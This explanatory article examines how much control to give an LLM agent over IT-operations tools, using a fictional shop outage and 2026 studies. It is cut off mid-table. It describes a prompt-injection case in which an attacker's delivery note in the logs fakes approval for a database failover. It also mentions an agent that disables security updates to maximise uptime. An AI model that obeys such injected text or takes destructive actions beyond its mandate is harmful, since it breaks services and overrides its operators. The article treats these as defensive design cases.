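# Adding an LLM agent to deterministic tools: layered safeguards and how much autonomy to grant

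## What an agent adds to a set of fixed tools

An LLM agent for IT operations is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses which operational tools to run while it investigates or repairs a fault. Teams that run online services have long had such tools, including commands for reading error logs, restarting a stuck program or undoing a bad software release. Until recently, a person typed those commands or a script ran them in a set order.

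Most of these tools are deterministic. Code fixes their behaviour, so the same input and system state give the same result. The orchestration layer is the software that decides which tools run, in what order, with what inputs and when to stop. A fixed procedure, such as an automated runbook, runs a tested sequence of tool calls without a model choosing the steps. Adding an agent leaves the tools unchanged but lets a model make some or all of the orchestration decisions.

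### An alert at an online shop

In a fictional online shop, the checkout service calls a payments service to charge the customer, and payments calls a fraud-check service before it contacts the bank. All three keep their data in one database. At 19:40 an engineer editing fraud-check's configuration accidentally lowers its limit on open database connections from 100 to 10. Ten connections are enough when traffic is low, but as evening traffic builds, requests queue for a free connection, calls from payments time out, and customers get an error page at checkout. At 20:05 an alert fires for checkout, two services away from the fault, because 6% of checkouts are failing instead of the usual 0.2%.

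The shop has seven tools. Four perform read actions, which only retrieve information: metrics, logs, a list of recent deployments (including configuration changes), and a map of which services depend on which. The other three perform write actions, which change the system by restarting a service, rolling back a deployment, or failing over the database (moving all traffic from the main copy to a standby).

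The shop's runbook for this alert checks for a checkout deployment in the past hour and, if it finds one, rolls it back. Otherwise, it restarts checkout, waits five minutes, checks the error rate again and pages the on-call engineer if the rate is still high. Tonight nobody has deployed checkout since yesterday, so the runbook restarts it, the errors continue, and the runbook pages the engineer at about 20:11. It has done little harm and has ruled out two common causes, but it does not check payments or fraud-check because nobody wrote that step. A person now has to do the root cause analysis, the search for the fault that started the failure as opposed to the symptoms it caused.

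### Tool calling and the agent loop

An agent would start from the same alert and the same seven tools. The developer tells the model each tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model produces structured text, such as the tool name "logs" with the inputs "payments" and "last 30 minutes". *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything itself. The developer's software, or in some cases Anthropic's, runs the operation and returns the result. Ordinary code can therefore refuse, alter or delay a call before anything happens, which matters a good deal for safety.

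The agent loop repeats that exchange:

1. The software sends the model its instructions, the tool descriptions and the alert.
2. The model returns either a tool call or a final message.
3. If it is a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text so far.
4. The software sends the lengthened text back to the model, and the loop continues from step 2 until a stopping rule applies.

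*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex adds each result to the prompt and queries the model again, so the prompt grows with every call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. A model can process only so much text at once, so when the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. During an investigation, a wrong conclusion from the third call is still in the prompt when the model chooses the tenth, and the shortened version may omit a detail that looked minor early on. An operations team therefore needs to keep the trace (the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results) outside the model's prompt.

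An agent's run ordinarily ends when the model stops asking for tools, so the model judges when the work is finished. Developers can also set a step budget, a limit on tool calls, time or tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) after which the agent must stop or hand over, but they have to remember to add it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents a kit for building agents, lists "no limit" as the default for both the number of tool-use turns and the money spent. In the page's example, an agent repairing failing software tests runs the tests, reads two files, then edits one and runs the tests again. A cap of two turns would have stopped it before the edit. Refusing a tool call does not end the run. The model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries something else, so an agent that is not allowed to restart a service could well ask for a rollback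 next.

At the shop, a good run might go like this:

1. Metrics for checkout: nearly all the failures occur at the payment step.
2. The dependency map: payments calls fraud-check and the bank.
3. Logs for payments: requests time out while waiting for fraud-check.
4. Logs for fraud-check: requests time out while waiting for a database connection.
5. Metrics for the database: it is healthy, and its load has fallen.
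6. Recent deployments for fraud-check: at 19:40 a configuration change cut the connection limit from 100 to 10.

The agent then stops, reports the cause, and recommends rolling back that one change. It chose every call after the first based on what an earlier one had returned, and this is what an agent adds to the tools. The advantage is in faults that nobody has written a script for, where somebody has to read an unfamiliar log line and work out where to look next. An engineer could write a script that walks the dependency map and lists every recent change within three services of the alert, and that script would have found this particular fault in seconds.

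The loop can also go wrong without any tool failing. Suppose the model stops investigating after the fourth call. "Timed out waiting for a database connection" suggests a database fault, and the shop has a failover tool for those. The agent uses it, every service loses its connections for a while, and fraud-check still has the same limit of 10.

### Workflows, agents and the range between them

The usual vocabulary for these arrangements comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024). In a workflow, code fixes the order of the steps, some of which may call a language model. In an agent, the model uses the results so far to choose the next tool call. People were already using "agent" loosely. In a short commentary on the post, also titled *Building effective agents*, Willison complained that most of them seemed to assume everyone else shared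 their definition, and he welcomed the post for stating a definition and keeping to it.

A workflow can include a model without being an agent. If the shop's runbook had a model summarise the checkout logs before paging the engineer, it would still be a workflow, because the summary would come at the same point whatever the logs contained. It would become an agent if the model used the logs to choose which service to examine next.

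Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a software kit for building agent systems, describes a range from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything" and places most real applications between the two. In those applications, code lays out the process and agents handle the steps that need reasoning. The developer can assign each step to a model, to code or to a person. The shop could let code collect the standard metrics, let an agent investigate with the read tools only, and leave any write action to the engineer.

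Anthropic recommends the simplest solution that works, which may mean no agent at all, and Microsoft tells developers to write a function instead of using an agent if a function can do the task. This advice deserves more weight because it runs somewhat against the interest of both companies, which sell tools for building agents.

### What "deterministic" promises

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* uses a weather function as an example of determinism because it fetches the weather in New York the same way on every call. A deterministic tool's output still depends on the state of the world as well as its input. In a live system that state keeps changing, so the same metrics query returns different numbers at 20:05 and 20:10.

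Determinism doesn't make a tool safe either. A deterministic delete command does what its code specifies, even when it is given the wrong folder. The agent decides when to call the tool and with what inputs, and the agent is not deterministic. The same model can respond to the same alert with different calls on two evenings. According to the Anthropic post, agents call the wrong tool, call the right tool with the wrong inputs, make too few calls, or misread the results. At the shop, any of these mistakes could happen even if every tool worked correctly.

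| Tool | Action | Harm possible when the tool works exactly as coded |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Read | A very broad query slows the monitoring system during the incident |
| Logs | Read | The result contains customer data, or text that an outsider wrote |
| Recent deployments | Read | The newest change is unrelated and misdirects the search |
| Service dependencies | Read | An out-of-date map leaves out the faulty service |
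| Restart a service | Write | Requests in progress fail, and evidence held in memory disappears |
| Roll back a deployment | Write | A sound release goes, along with any security fix in it |
| Fail over the database | Write | Every service is interrupted, and the latest orders vanish if the standby lags behind |

Separating tools that read from tools that write is the most useful first step, but it is coarse. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's author state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeat call is safe, and whether it reaches outside its own environment. The safety of repeat calls is easy to overlook. "Roll back fraud-check to version 41" has the same effect however often it runs, but "roll back fraud-check by one version" goes back two versions if the first call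 worked and the agent, unsure whether it did, tries again. Under the standard, a tool without labels is treated as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches outside its environment. The standard also defines every label as a hint that may be wrong, so a label cannot replace a real restriction.

### Honest error and hostile input

An agent can make a damaging call because the model was mistaken or because somebody tricked it. The wrongful failover at the shop was a mistake, as the model drew a plausible conclusion too early. An agent can also do damage by following its goal literally when somebody stated the goal badly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent with the goal of maximising uptime that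 disables security updates because they require reboots.

In prompt injection, hostile input in the data a model reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Suppose the shop's checkout logs include the delivery note from each failed order. An attacker places an order whose note claims that the main database is corrupt and that the on-call engineer has approved an immediate failover. When the agent reads the logs as part of its job, the note enters the prompt alongside the team's instructions.

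Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by marking which part of a query is data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the same fix does not work for language models. A model predicts the next token from all the text in front of it and enforces no boundary between instructions and data, so there may never be a complete fix. David C recommends that designers plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and constrain those tools with safeguards outside the model. On that assumption, anyone who can type a delivery note at the shop might be able to run the failover command.

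It is hard to establish how often each kind of harm occurs. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranked prompt injection first among risks to LLM applications in August 2026, although it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop such attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database, but the count would also be low if attackers had seldom tried. The evidence is firmer for what OWASP calls excessive agency, where a system has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. This risk rose from sixth place to third, and in OWASP (2026)'s announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the one on which expert judgment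 and the incident record agree most clearly. These rankings cover all kinds of LLM applications, so they are only a rough guide to operations work.

Honest errors and attacks call for different tests. A team can estimate the rate of honest error by running the agent on past incidents and counting its mistakes. A low average error rate is weak evidence of safety against an attacker, who searches for one input that works. Both causes can lead to the same harm, however. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the problem as damaging actions that follow from a model's faulty output, whatever caused the fault. The shop's database fails over in the same way whether the model misread a timeout or followed instructions in a delivery note. A limit on the failover tool therefore covers both cases, while better instructions to the model mostly help with honest error.

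No single limit is dependable enough to use alone, so defence in depth combines several different safeguards to keep one failure from causing harm by itself. The shop might give the agent an account that has no permission to fail over the database, have code reject any call that restarts more than one service, and require the engineer's consent for a rollback. If a delivery note misleads the model, the missing permission still blocks the failover, and if somebody grants that permission by accident, harm still occurs only if the model also goes wrong. Defence in depth is much older than language models, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, a review of public comments to the US standards agency NIST, found widespread agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. One adaptation concerns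 what counts as a different safeguard, because a second model that checks the first one's work will read the same delivery note and may be misled too.

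## Choosing whether code or the model decides the next step

The online shop could set up its response to the checkout alert in four ways, each giving the model more control than the one before. Code can run the tools without a model. Code can run the tools and call a model at set points. A model can write a complete workflow, which the software then runs without it. Or a model can work as an agent and choose every step.

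### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What can vary between runs | What the team can check beforehand | Model calls per alert at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | What the tools return | Every path through the code | None |
| Code with model calls at set points | Also the model's answers, and any branch that depends on them | The order of the steps and the possible branches, but not the answers | One, to summarise the logs |
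| Workflow written by a model | Once the team has saved it, only what the tools return | The finished workflow, before it touches a live system | None, after one or more to write it |
| Agent | Which tools run, in what order, with what inputs, and when the run ends | The tools and the limits on them, but not the path | Seven in the good run: six tool calls and a report |

Code alone costs almost nothing to run, but somebody has to write and maintain every branch. It also can't handle a fault that nobody foresaw, as the shop's runbook showed.

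*Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) describes a system that looks for software bugs and calls a model at set points. Two runs on the same code follow the same graph of steps and differ only in the model's answers. A script computes every count, and no agent judges its own results. A model's answer can still determine what a system like this does. If the shop's code used a model to check whether the logs pointed to a database fault, and ran the failover on a "yes", one wrong "yes" would interrupt every service. But the team would know beforehand that failover was one of two possible outcomes, and could test both.

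When a model writes the workflow, it has to reason through the task only once. Parmar (2026), in *Separating Intelligence from Execution*, had an agent explore the available tools and write a file of tool calls, which a separate program then ran. The 67-step workflow copied the inventory of a live Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that runs a company's software) into a database in under 45 seconds. When the agent saves a file, the program rejects it if it has a structural error, such as an unknown type of step, but only warns if it cannot find a tool.

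By Parmar's figures, writing the workflow took about 54,000 tokens and each run takes about 150, while an agent doing the whole job each time would use 1.2 million per run. The workflow would therefore save tokens even if it ran only once. However, Parmar estimated the agent's usage by assuming about 2,000 steps and a fixed number of tokens for each. A real agent might use more, because its prompt grows with every call, or far less, if it could write a short script for the repetitive part. The workflow format also has loops but no "if", because Parmar thinks the agent should handle branching. The format therefore couldn't express the shop's runbook, which rolls back checkout only if it finds a recent deployment.

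As the blog post *Workflow vs. Agent* points out, a plan that a model wrote is still a workflow if it runs to the end unchanged. If the model can revise the plan while it is running, the system is an agent.

Two controlled comparisons from 2026 measured the trade-off between letting a model or code decide the next step, and neither neatly fits the usual account that agents adapt and code is dependable. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives roughly that account, in which freer loops can respond to unexpected states but are more prone to drift and repeated failure, while tighter control is more reliable but can restrict exploration too much.

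### Translating COBOL under fixed and model control

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of controlling three models as they translate programs into Python from COBOL, a decades-old language that banks and governments still depend on. The programs came from a standard suite of 382, averaging about 1,200 lines, with ready-made tests. Only control of the execution changed, while the prompts, tools and settings stayed the same. Under fixed control, code applied the model's edits, validated them and ran the tests in a set order, with a limited number of retries. Under model control, the model picked the tools and their order, chose how to repair a failure and decided when to stop.

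They measured accuracy as the share of a program's tests on which the translation gave the same output as the original. A run counted as a success only if the translation ran without errors and passed every test. They also repeated the runs and took the 5th percentile of accuracy, the level that the worst 5% of runs fell below.

| Model | Control | Mean accuracy | 5th-percentile accuracy | Success rate |
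|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.902 |
| | Model | 0.964 | 0.956 | 0.918 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.910 |
| | Model | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.937 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Fixed | 0.961 | 0.951 | 0.872 |
| | Model | 0.958 | 0.941 | 0.906 |

Fixed control was slightly more accurate than model control with every model, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points on the mean and 0.3 to 1 point at the 5th percentile. Model control had a higher success rate with every model, by a larger margin of 1.6 to 3.4 points. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 9% of runs failed under fixed control and 6.3% under model control.

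Model control had the higher success rate but the lower average test score because its failed runs passed fewer tests. A successful run passes every test, so the scores of failed runs can be roughly estimated from the published averages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed runs passed about 65% of their tests under fixed control and 56% under model control. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the figures are about 66% and 43%.

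Lwin and Kumar report the success rates in the body of the paper but not in the abstract, which describes fixed control as comparable in accuracy, steadier and cheaper. The abstract doesn't mention that model control more often produced a fully working program, which is arguably what a person commissioning a translation wants.

The difference in cost is much larger. Model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens as fixed control. For the programs that read and write files in sequence, a successful translation cost about $40 under fixed control and more than $140 under model control.

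Lwin and Kumar give neither the number of repeated runs nor confidence intervals, so an accuracy difference of 0.002 could be noise, although the difference favours the same approach for all three models. Their totals for tests passed, 9,006 under fixed control and 8,986 under model control, also do not match the sums of their own rows, 9,084 and 9,029, but fixed control passes more tests either way. Translation is a favourable case for fixed control because the stages are familiar and a test suite catches most mistakes. An operations team rarely has a test suite that can check whether a diagnosis is right.

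### Writing the whole workflow first, or choosing each step

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOrch*, compared an agent with a workflow that the same model had written in advance. Some of them work at Workato, which sells business-automation software. They started from 650 procedures that people had already automated there, with steps in services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce, and made 3,220 variants with different inputs, branches and faults, several for each procedure. In one condition, the model wrote one complete workflow per procedure, which then ran on every variant with no further model calls. In the other, the model handled each variant from the start, making one tool call at a time and reading the result. Both conditions used the same task description, the same 64 tools and simulated services.

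The main score averages two marks. The first measures how closely the tool calls matched the original procedure in choice, order, inputs and branches. The second measures whether the run made the right changes and no others. Every model scored higher when it chose each step than it did with written workflows. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50.78% when choosing each step and 10.11% with written workflows, a gap of 40.67 points. Claude Opus 5 Thinking, the strongest model tested, scored 68.41% and 59.88%, a gap of 8.53 points.

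The two approaches converge much less on a stricter score that Liu and colleagues also report, which counts a run as correct only if both its changes and its final output are right, whatever path it took. On that score, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 30.06% when choosing each step and 4.32% when writing workflows, while Claude Opus 5 Thinking reached 55.31% and 32.33%. The gap shrank from about 26 points to 23. Models have become much better at writing workflows, but on this score, the closest measure of whether the job got done, they improved almost as much at choosing each step.

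Having the model choose each step took 23.2 times as many model calls as having it write a complete workflow in advance, averaged over three models, and 3.64 times as much generated text. Claude Opus 5 Thinking generated only about 40% more text when choosing each step, since a complete workflow is long and each tool call is short. Each written workflow served about five variants in the test, so a company that ran the same workflow thousands of times would save far more.

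The two conditions also differ in what the model sees. A model that chooses each step sees the actual inputs, such as the customer's name or the size of an order, while a model that writes the workflow sees only a general description. Liu and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap by showing six models the inputs before they wrote the workflow. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.18 points, so seeing the inputs did not close the gap. The remaining advantage of choosing each step could come from reading the intermediate results, deciding in smaller pieces, or both, and the experiment cannot separate them.

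Many of the written workflows failed because of simple errors, such as passing a tool an input of the wrong type or referring to a result that no earlier step had produced. Eight models repaired 641 invalid workflows after receiving feedback, and automatic checks could have found the original fault in all 641 before anything ran. In a smaller test with three models, error messages from such checks alone produced about three quarters as much improvement as feedback from running the workflows. The shop could use the same kind of check to reject a workflow that gives the rollback tool a service name where it expects a version number. The check would not detect a valid workflow that rolled back the wrong service.

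Choosing each step outperformed written workflows by a wider margin on longer procedures. Averaged over 31 models, the gap on the main score was 26.3 points for procedures with one or two tool calls and 38.3 points for those with six or more. The gap grew almost entirely because the accuracy of written workflows fell from 18.8% to 8.3%, while step-by-step accuracy stayed around 46%.

The study measured both conditions against code that people had written and maintained. It therefore compares two ways of using a model to reproduce a known procedure, and a team that already has a tested procedure has no reason to replace it with either.

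### Do loops and branches belong in code?

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that most agent software wrongly lets the model control looping, branching and stopping. These operations have to happen exactly as specified, which programming languages guarantee. A model is useful for tasks with no single right output, such as summarising a text or judging a result. When it also controls the steps, every decision about what to do next is a sample from a probability distribution. Their example is a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A three-line loop visits all eight, but a model that runs the loop itself may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A stronger model makes these mistakes less often, but small error rates still add up over a long run.

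They make the same point about rules. An instruction in a prompt, such as "run the checks before writing the file", is only a request, and the model may no longer follow it by the fifth step. Code can enforce the rule by running the checks first. Finally, they argue that code control limits how much the prompt grows. For each model call, the prompt needs only the functions that led to that call and short summaries of finished work, so its length depends on how deeply the calls are nested rather than on how many steps have run.

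Qi and colleagues still let the model decide a good deal. Code can prompt it to choose the next stage and then branch on the answer. For an open-ended search, code can run a loop where the model picks each step, but code sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks. Such a loop is hard to distinguish from an agent with a step budget. They also accept that model control may suit exploratory work without a known structure. They claim that people should write the known structure of a job as code.

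The best support for that claim comes from operations work. In *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) automated the troubleshooting guides that on-call engineers follow at Microsoft. A model turns each guide into a graph of steps, and the engineers who wrote the guide review the graph. During an incident, code decides which step runs next, and a model carries out that step with tools. On 80 past incidents, they compared StepFly with an ordinary agent that had the same guides, the same instructions and nearly the same tools. With GPT-4.1, StepFly succeeded in 91.88% of runs and the agent in 71.25%. With three other models, the difference was 12 to 15 percentage points. The agent often announced its next step and then failed to make the tool call, the kind of unreliable completion that Qi and colleagues describe.

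The scoring favored code control, because a run had to follow the correct path through the guide as well as reach the right conclusion. An agent that found the cause by a shortcut would have failed. Engineers had also rewritten the guides for clarity beforehand. The result is good evidence about following a known guide, but it doesn't show what happens when no guide fits.

The COBOL study only partly supports the argument. The models completed more translations when they managed their own retries and stopping, which is the opposite of what we would expect if control by a model were unreliable in itself. The higher cost and the worse failures do fit the argument. A fixed sequence stops after its set retries even when one more attempt of a different kind would have worked. This may explain the advantage of model control, though Lwin and Kumar did not test it.

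A loop in code runs exactly as many times as the code specifies, but the code may specify the wrong number or loop over the wrong list. In *AgentOrch*, the written workflows had their loops and branches in code, and they did worse than agents. The gap was wider when the procedure had more branches. Qi and colleagues anticipate this problem when they object to plans written by a model, because the software will carry out a wrong plan exactly as written. But they accept new functions written by a model if each one passes its tests before anyone relies on it. So testing the code before running it protects the team, and whether a person or a model wrote it matters less.

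The evidence is mixed for long tasks whose course is hard to predict. In *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent worked in rounds on 80 large programming tasks, three times each. After each round, either code repeated the original goal or a second model read a progress report and decided what the agent should do next. Repeating the goal succeeded in 31.25% of runs and cost $9.47 a run. Across the six models tested in the deciding role, success ranged from 24.17% to 36.25% and cost from $11.58 to $34.68 a run. Four of the six beat the repeated goal, but the best succeeded in only 12 more of the 240 runs. When the agent was given the task once and left alone, it succeeded in 27.5% of runs and cost $2.61 a run.

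The choice of model can matter as much as whether code or the model decides the next step. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, changing the model inside the same agent software moved the share of solved tasks by up to 51.5 percentage points. Qi and colleagues are right that no change of model provides a guarantee, but a weak model in a well-designed workflow may still do worse than a strong one choosing its own steps.

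Qi and colleagues tested their code-controlled agent on three groups of tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an AI system operates a desktop computer. It scored 86.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a limit of 15 steps. The public leaderboard gave the same model 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The comparison is only suggestive because Qi and colleagues did not rerun the leaderboard tests, and the systems may differ in tools and prompts as well as in whether code or the model decides the next step.

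### A decision procedure

These results support different arrangements for different kinds of work, and one incident can involve several kinds. A team should therefore divide the job into parts and ask four questions about each part.

1. Are the steps known in advance? If an engineer can write down what to do after every likely result, code should run the steps. If one of them needs a judgement about free text, code can call a model at that point.
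2. Can code check each result? A reliable check makes it safe to let a model try again. Without one, Lwin and Kumar expect fixed control to lose some of its advantage too, and a person has to judge the result.
3. How varied are the inputs? If only names and dates change, a saved workflow will serve for many runs. If each case needs different steps, adding more fixed steps helps little. In *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026), a second search on every question raised a fixed workflow's score from 0.1625 to 0.1698 out of 1 and nearly doubled its running time, because some questions needed more evidence and others were already answerable.
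4. What does a wrong step cost? If the answer is a few seconds, the average result matters most and the model can choose. If one mistake can interrupt the whole business, the worst case matters more, and the choice belongs to code or a person.

At the shop, code alone should collect the first facts, because the steps are the same for every alert. It fetches the error rates of checkout and the services checkout depends on, and lists their deployments and configuration changes from the past hour. Each query has a definite answer and changes nothing. At 20:05, that list would include the 19:40 cut in fraud-check's connection limit.

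Code can also run these queries all at once, which avoids having to guess the best order. One of the Microsoft guides that Mao and colleagues studied covers drops in availability, much like the shop's alert. It checks for known errors first, then for recent code changes, and finally for trouble in another service. About 73% of the incidents it handled came from another service, and running the independent checks in parallel let the system find that cause without waiting for the other checks.

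Reading the logs requires a model, but code can decide when to call it. Error messages come in too many forms for a script to interpret, but the team knows when it wants them summarised and which services they come from. Code can also check the quotations in the summary by searching for each one in the original logs.

Suppose the list showed nine recent changes that evening, or none. Nobody could then write down the next step in advance, because it would depend on what the last query returned. No automatic check can confirm a diagnosis, but a wrong query wastes only a few seconds as long as the agent has only the four read tools. This is the part of the job to give to an agent, with the engineer judging its conclusion. Benchmarks for root cause analysis give more direct evidence of how often agents find the right cause in such cases than a test of COBOL translation can.

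The engineer should decide whether to roll back fraud-check, and code should then carry out the rollback. The steps are known, and code can check afterwards whether the error rate has dropped, but a mistaken rollback removes a sound release. The same applies to failing over the database, where a mistake could do more harm.

A model could still write a workflow for the shop, but it should do so the next morning. It could draft a new runbook branch that compares every service's connection limit with its value a day earlier. An engineer could read the draft, run it against the previous night's data and correct it before the next alert.

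## When open-ended investigation finds the cause of a failure

If the list of recent changes does not explain the alert at the online shop, a person or an agent has to look for the cause. Two large studies from 2026 measured how well language models do this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, models that investigated step by step did about as well as models that answered in a single pass. In the other, agents that were free to choose what to look at identified the faulty service in almost four out of five cases.

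### Step-by-step reasoning over prepared alerts

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 diagnoses of 300 faults from two test systems. They wanted to study how models reason, so they used ordinary software to detect anomalies beforehand. It flagged metrics more than three standard deviations from their average, log messages that were rare or reported errors, and calls between services that were unusually slow or returned unusual status codes. The models received these alerts but not the raw data.

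A company can download and run all six models itself. The largest has 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). In the single pass, the model got all the alerts and a complete map of the system, and answered at once. In the agent loop, it got the same alerts and used deterministic tools to look up components, their neighbours and the routes between them. In the plan-first approach, it wrote a plan, carried it out with the same tools and revised it along the way. One model could not call tools, so it did only the single pass.

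Each answer ranked three possible causes. It counted as correct if one of the three gave both the right component and the right type of fault. Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized model, had the best score in every arrangement:

| System | Single pass | Agent loop | Plan first | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier: 24 components, 5 fault types | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Harder: 60 components, 15 fault types | 0.074 | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.004 |

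The agent loop did slightly worse on the easier system and slightly better on the harder one. Small models mostly did worse with more control. On the easier system, Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, had the right component among its three answers in 31% of single passes, 23% of agent loops and 5% of runs that planned first. More than three quarters of its planning runs ended in an execution error, such as reaching the step limit. On the harder system, however, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 found the right component in 33% of agent loops and only 19% of single passes.

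Some models did score better on describing how a fault had spread. On the easier system, Llama 3.3 gave a valid path in 61% of single passes, 73% of agent loops and 78% of runs that planned first. But a path counted as valid if it existed on the map, whether or not the fault had travelled along it. At the shop, "fraud-check to payments to checkout" would count as valid, and so would "database to payments to checkout", because payments uses the database.

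The tools in this study returned only parts of the map and the alerts, both of which the single pass already had in full. The experiment therefore measured whether a model reasons better in small steps over the same information. It did not test another possible advantage of an operations agent, the ability to fetch evidence nobody has collected yet. Riddell and colleagues consider interactive exploration necessary in production because a large system has too much data to put in one prompt.

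### Free investigation of raw data

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, studied 5,000 runs on 500 faults deliberately introduced into Train Ticket, an open-source test system. They compared nine agent designs, all using Qwen 3.5 Plus, and reran one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four are general-purpose agents made for research or coding. These wrote their own database queries over the raw metrics, logs and request records, which show each request's route through the services. The other five are built for root cause analysis, and each kept its own way of reading the data. A run counted as correct if it named a service where the fault was.

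| Design | How it investigates | Correct service | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Chooses each query from the results so far | 79.6% | $0.18 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Same | 79.2% | $0.21 |
| AIQ | Same | 77.6% | $0.19 |
| TaskWeaver | Follows a fixed plan | 65.2% | $0.09 |
| RCLAgent V2 | Checks each step of a request separately, with its own sub-agent | 53.4% | $0.13 |
| GoS | Sets its hypotheses at the start and tests only the most credible one | 48.2% | $0.01 |
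| OpenRCA agent | Stops as soon as it can give an answer | 46.6% | $0.05 |
| OpsAgent | Reads prepared data and makes no queries | 45.8% | $0.01 |
| mABC | Does not return to the evidence | 42.6% | $0.04 |
| ThinkDepth.ai with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chooses each query from the results so far | 90.0% | $4.64 |

The top three designs were built for purposes other than diagnosing faults, yet they beat all five designs built for it. Only two points separated the three, which could easily be chance with 500 cases. Changing the model inside ThinkDepth.ai made a larger difference, raising its accuracy by 10.8 points.

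### Why the results differ

Differences in scoring explain part of the gap. Lu and colleagues asked only for the faulty service, while Riddell and colleagues also asked for the type of fault and, on the easier system, the exact running copy of the service. But even when Riddell and colleagues scored location alone, the best model's first answer was right only 36% of the time.

The choice of models explains more. Riddell and colleagues used only models that a company could run on its own machines, because logs are often confidential. Most were small or old by 2026, and several could barely stick to a plan. But model strength can't explain why the designs in the other study scored so differently, because nine of the ten configurations used the same model.

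Preparing the alerts beforehand saves the model from reading millions of lines, but it can remove the clue needed to find the cause. The software in Riddell and colleagues' study kept only the first of many similar log messages from a component. At the shop, the alerts would show the model that fraud-check had timed out waiting for a database connection, but not whether that had happened twice or 5,000 times. More alerts did not always help. Withholding the alerts about calls between services usually raised accuracy, by up to about 7 points, because these alerts were numerous and drew attention away from rarer signals. Withholding the metric alerts typically lowered location accuracy by 7 to 15 points.

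The harder system used by Riddell and colleagues comes from the online-market part of OpenRCA, a collection of 335 recorded failures. A later study, *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the raw records and tested the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 on the most recent fifth of OpenRCA. Codex's first answer was completely correct in 23.2% of the market cases, compared with a best first-answer score of 3.5% in Riddell and colleagues' study. The purpose-built OpenRCA agent also reached 23.2% with GPT-5.5, so the improvement on these cases probably came from the stronger model, the raw data or both, and a freer design added nothing.

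The top three designs can be compared only loosely with the purpose-built ones, because the purpose-built designs read different data and some lacked components that their developers had not released. TaskWeaver is a better comparison for judging how much the freedom to investigate helped, because it queried the same database with the same model. It scored 12 to 14 points lower than the top three. It also made about 14 rounds of queries per case, while the top three made 45 to 54, so it may have done worse because of its fixed plan, because it looked at less evidence, or both.

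Huang and colleagues removed one of these problems by giving every design the same information. They used OpenRCA and a second benchmark, RCAEval, and required the complete cause, including the fault type and starting time where these applied. With GPT-5.5, Codex, a general agent, averaged 51.2%, the OpenRCA agent 16.8% and mABC 9.4%. Codex also had the highest average with each of the other three models.

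The result on OpenRCA itself is weaker than the averages suggest. The OpenRCA agent beat the general agent there with two of the four models, by 26.4% to 25.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 28.0% to 20.2% with DeepSeek-V4. On RCAEval, which it was not designed for, its average over the four models fell to 5.1%, against 38.0% for the general agents. A purpose-built agent can therefore compete with a general one on the kind of system it was built for and fail badly on another. The general agents scored at least as well on RCAEval as on OpenRCA with all four models, which matters to a team whose system resembles neither benchmark.

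These results are not evidence against a well-tested runbook. The lower-scoring designs were agents and workflows whose developers fixed in advance how to investigate every fault. A runbook covers one known fault, and neither Lu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested one. When Mao and colleagues tested troubleshooting guides at Microsoft, code that made the model follow the guide did better than an agent that could depart from it. Open-ended investigation is for alerts that the runbook's steps don't resolve. If a bad checkout deployment causes the shop's next alert, the existing runbook will roll it back without a model.

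### Distance from the fault, and the price of an answer

Lu and colleagues also sorted their cases by the number of steps between the faulty service and the one that raised the alert. The shop's fault is two steps away, from fraud-check to payments to checkout, so it falls in their group of faults closest to the alert.

| Design and model | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
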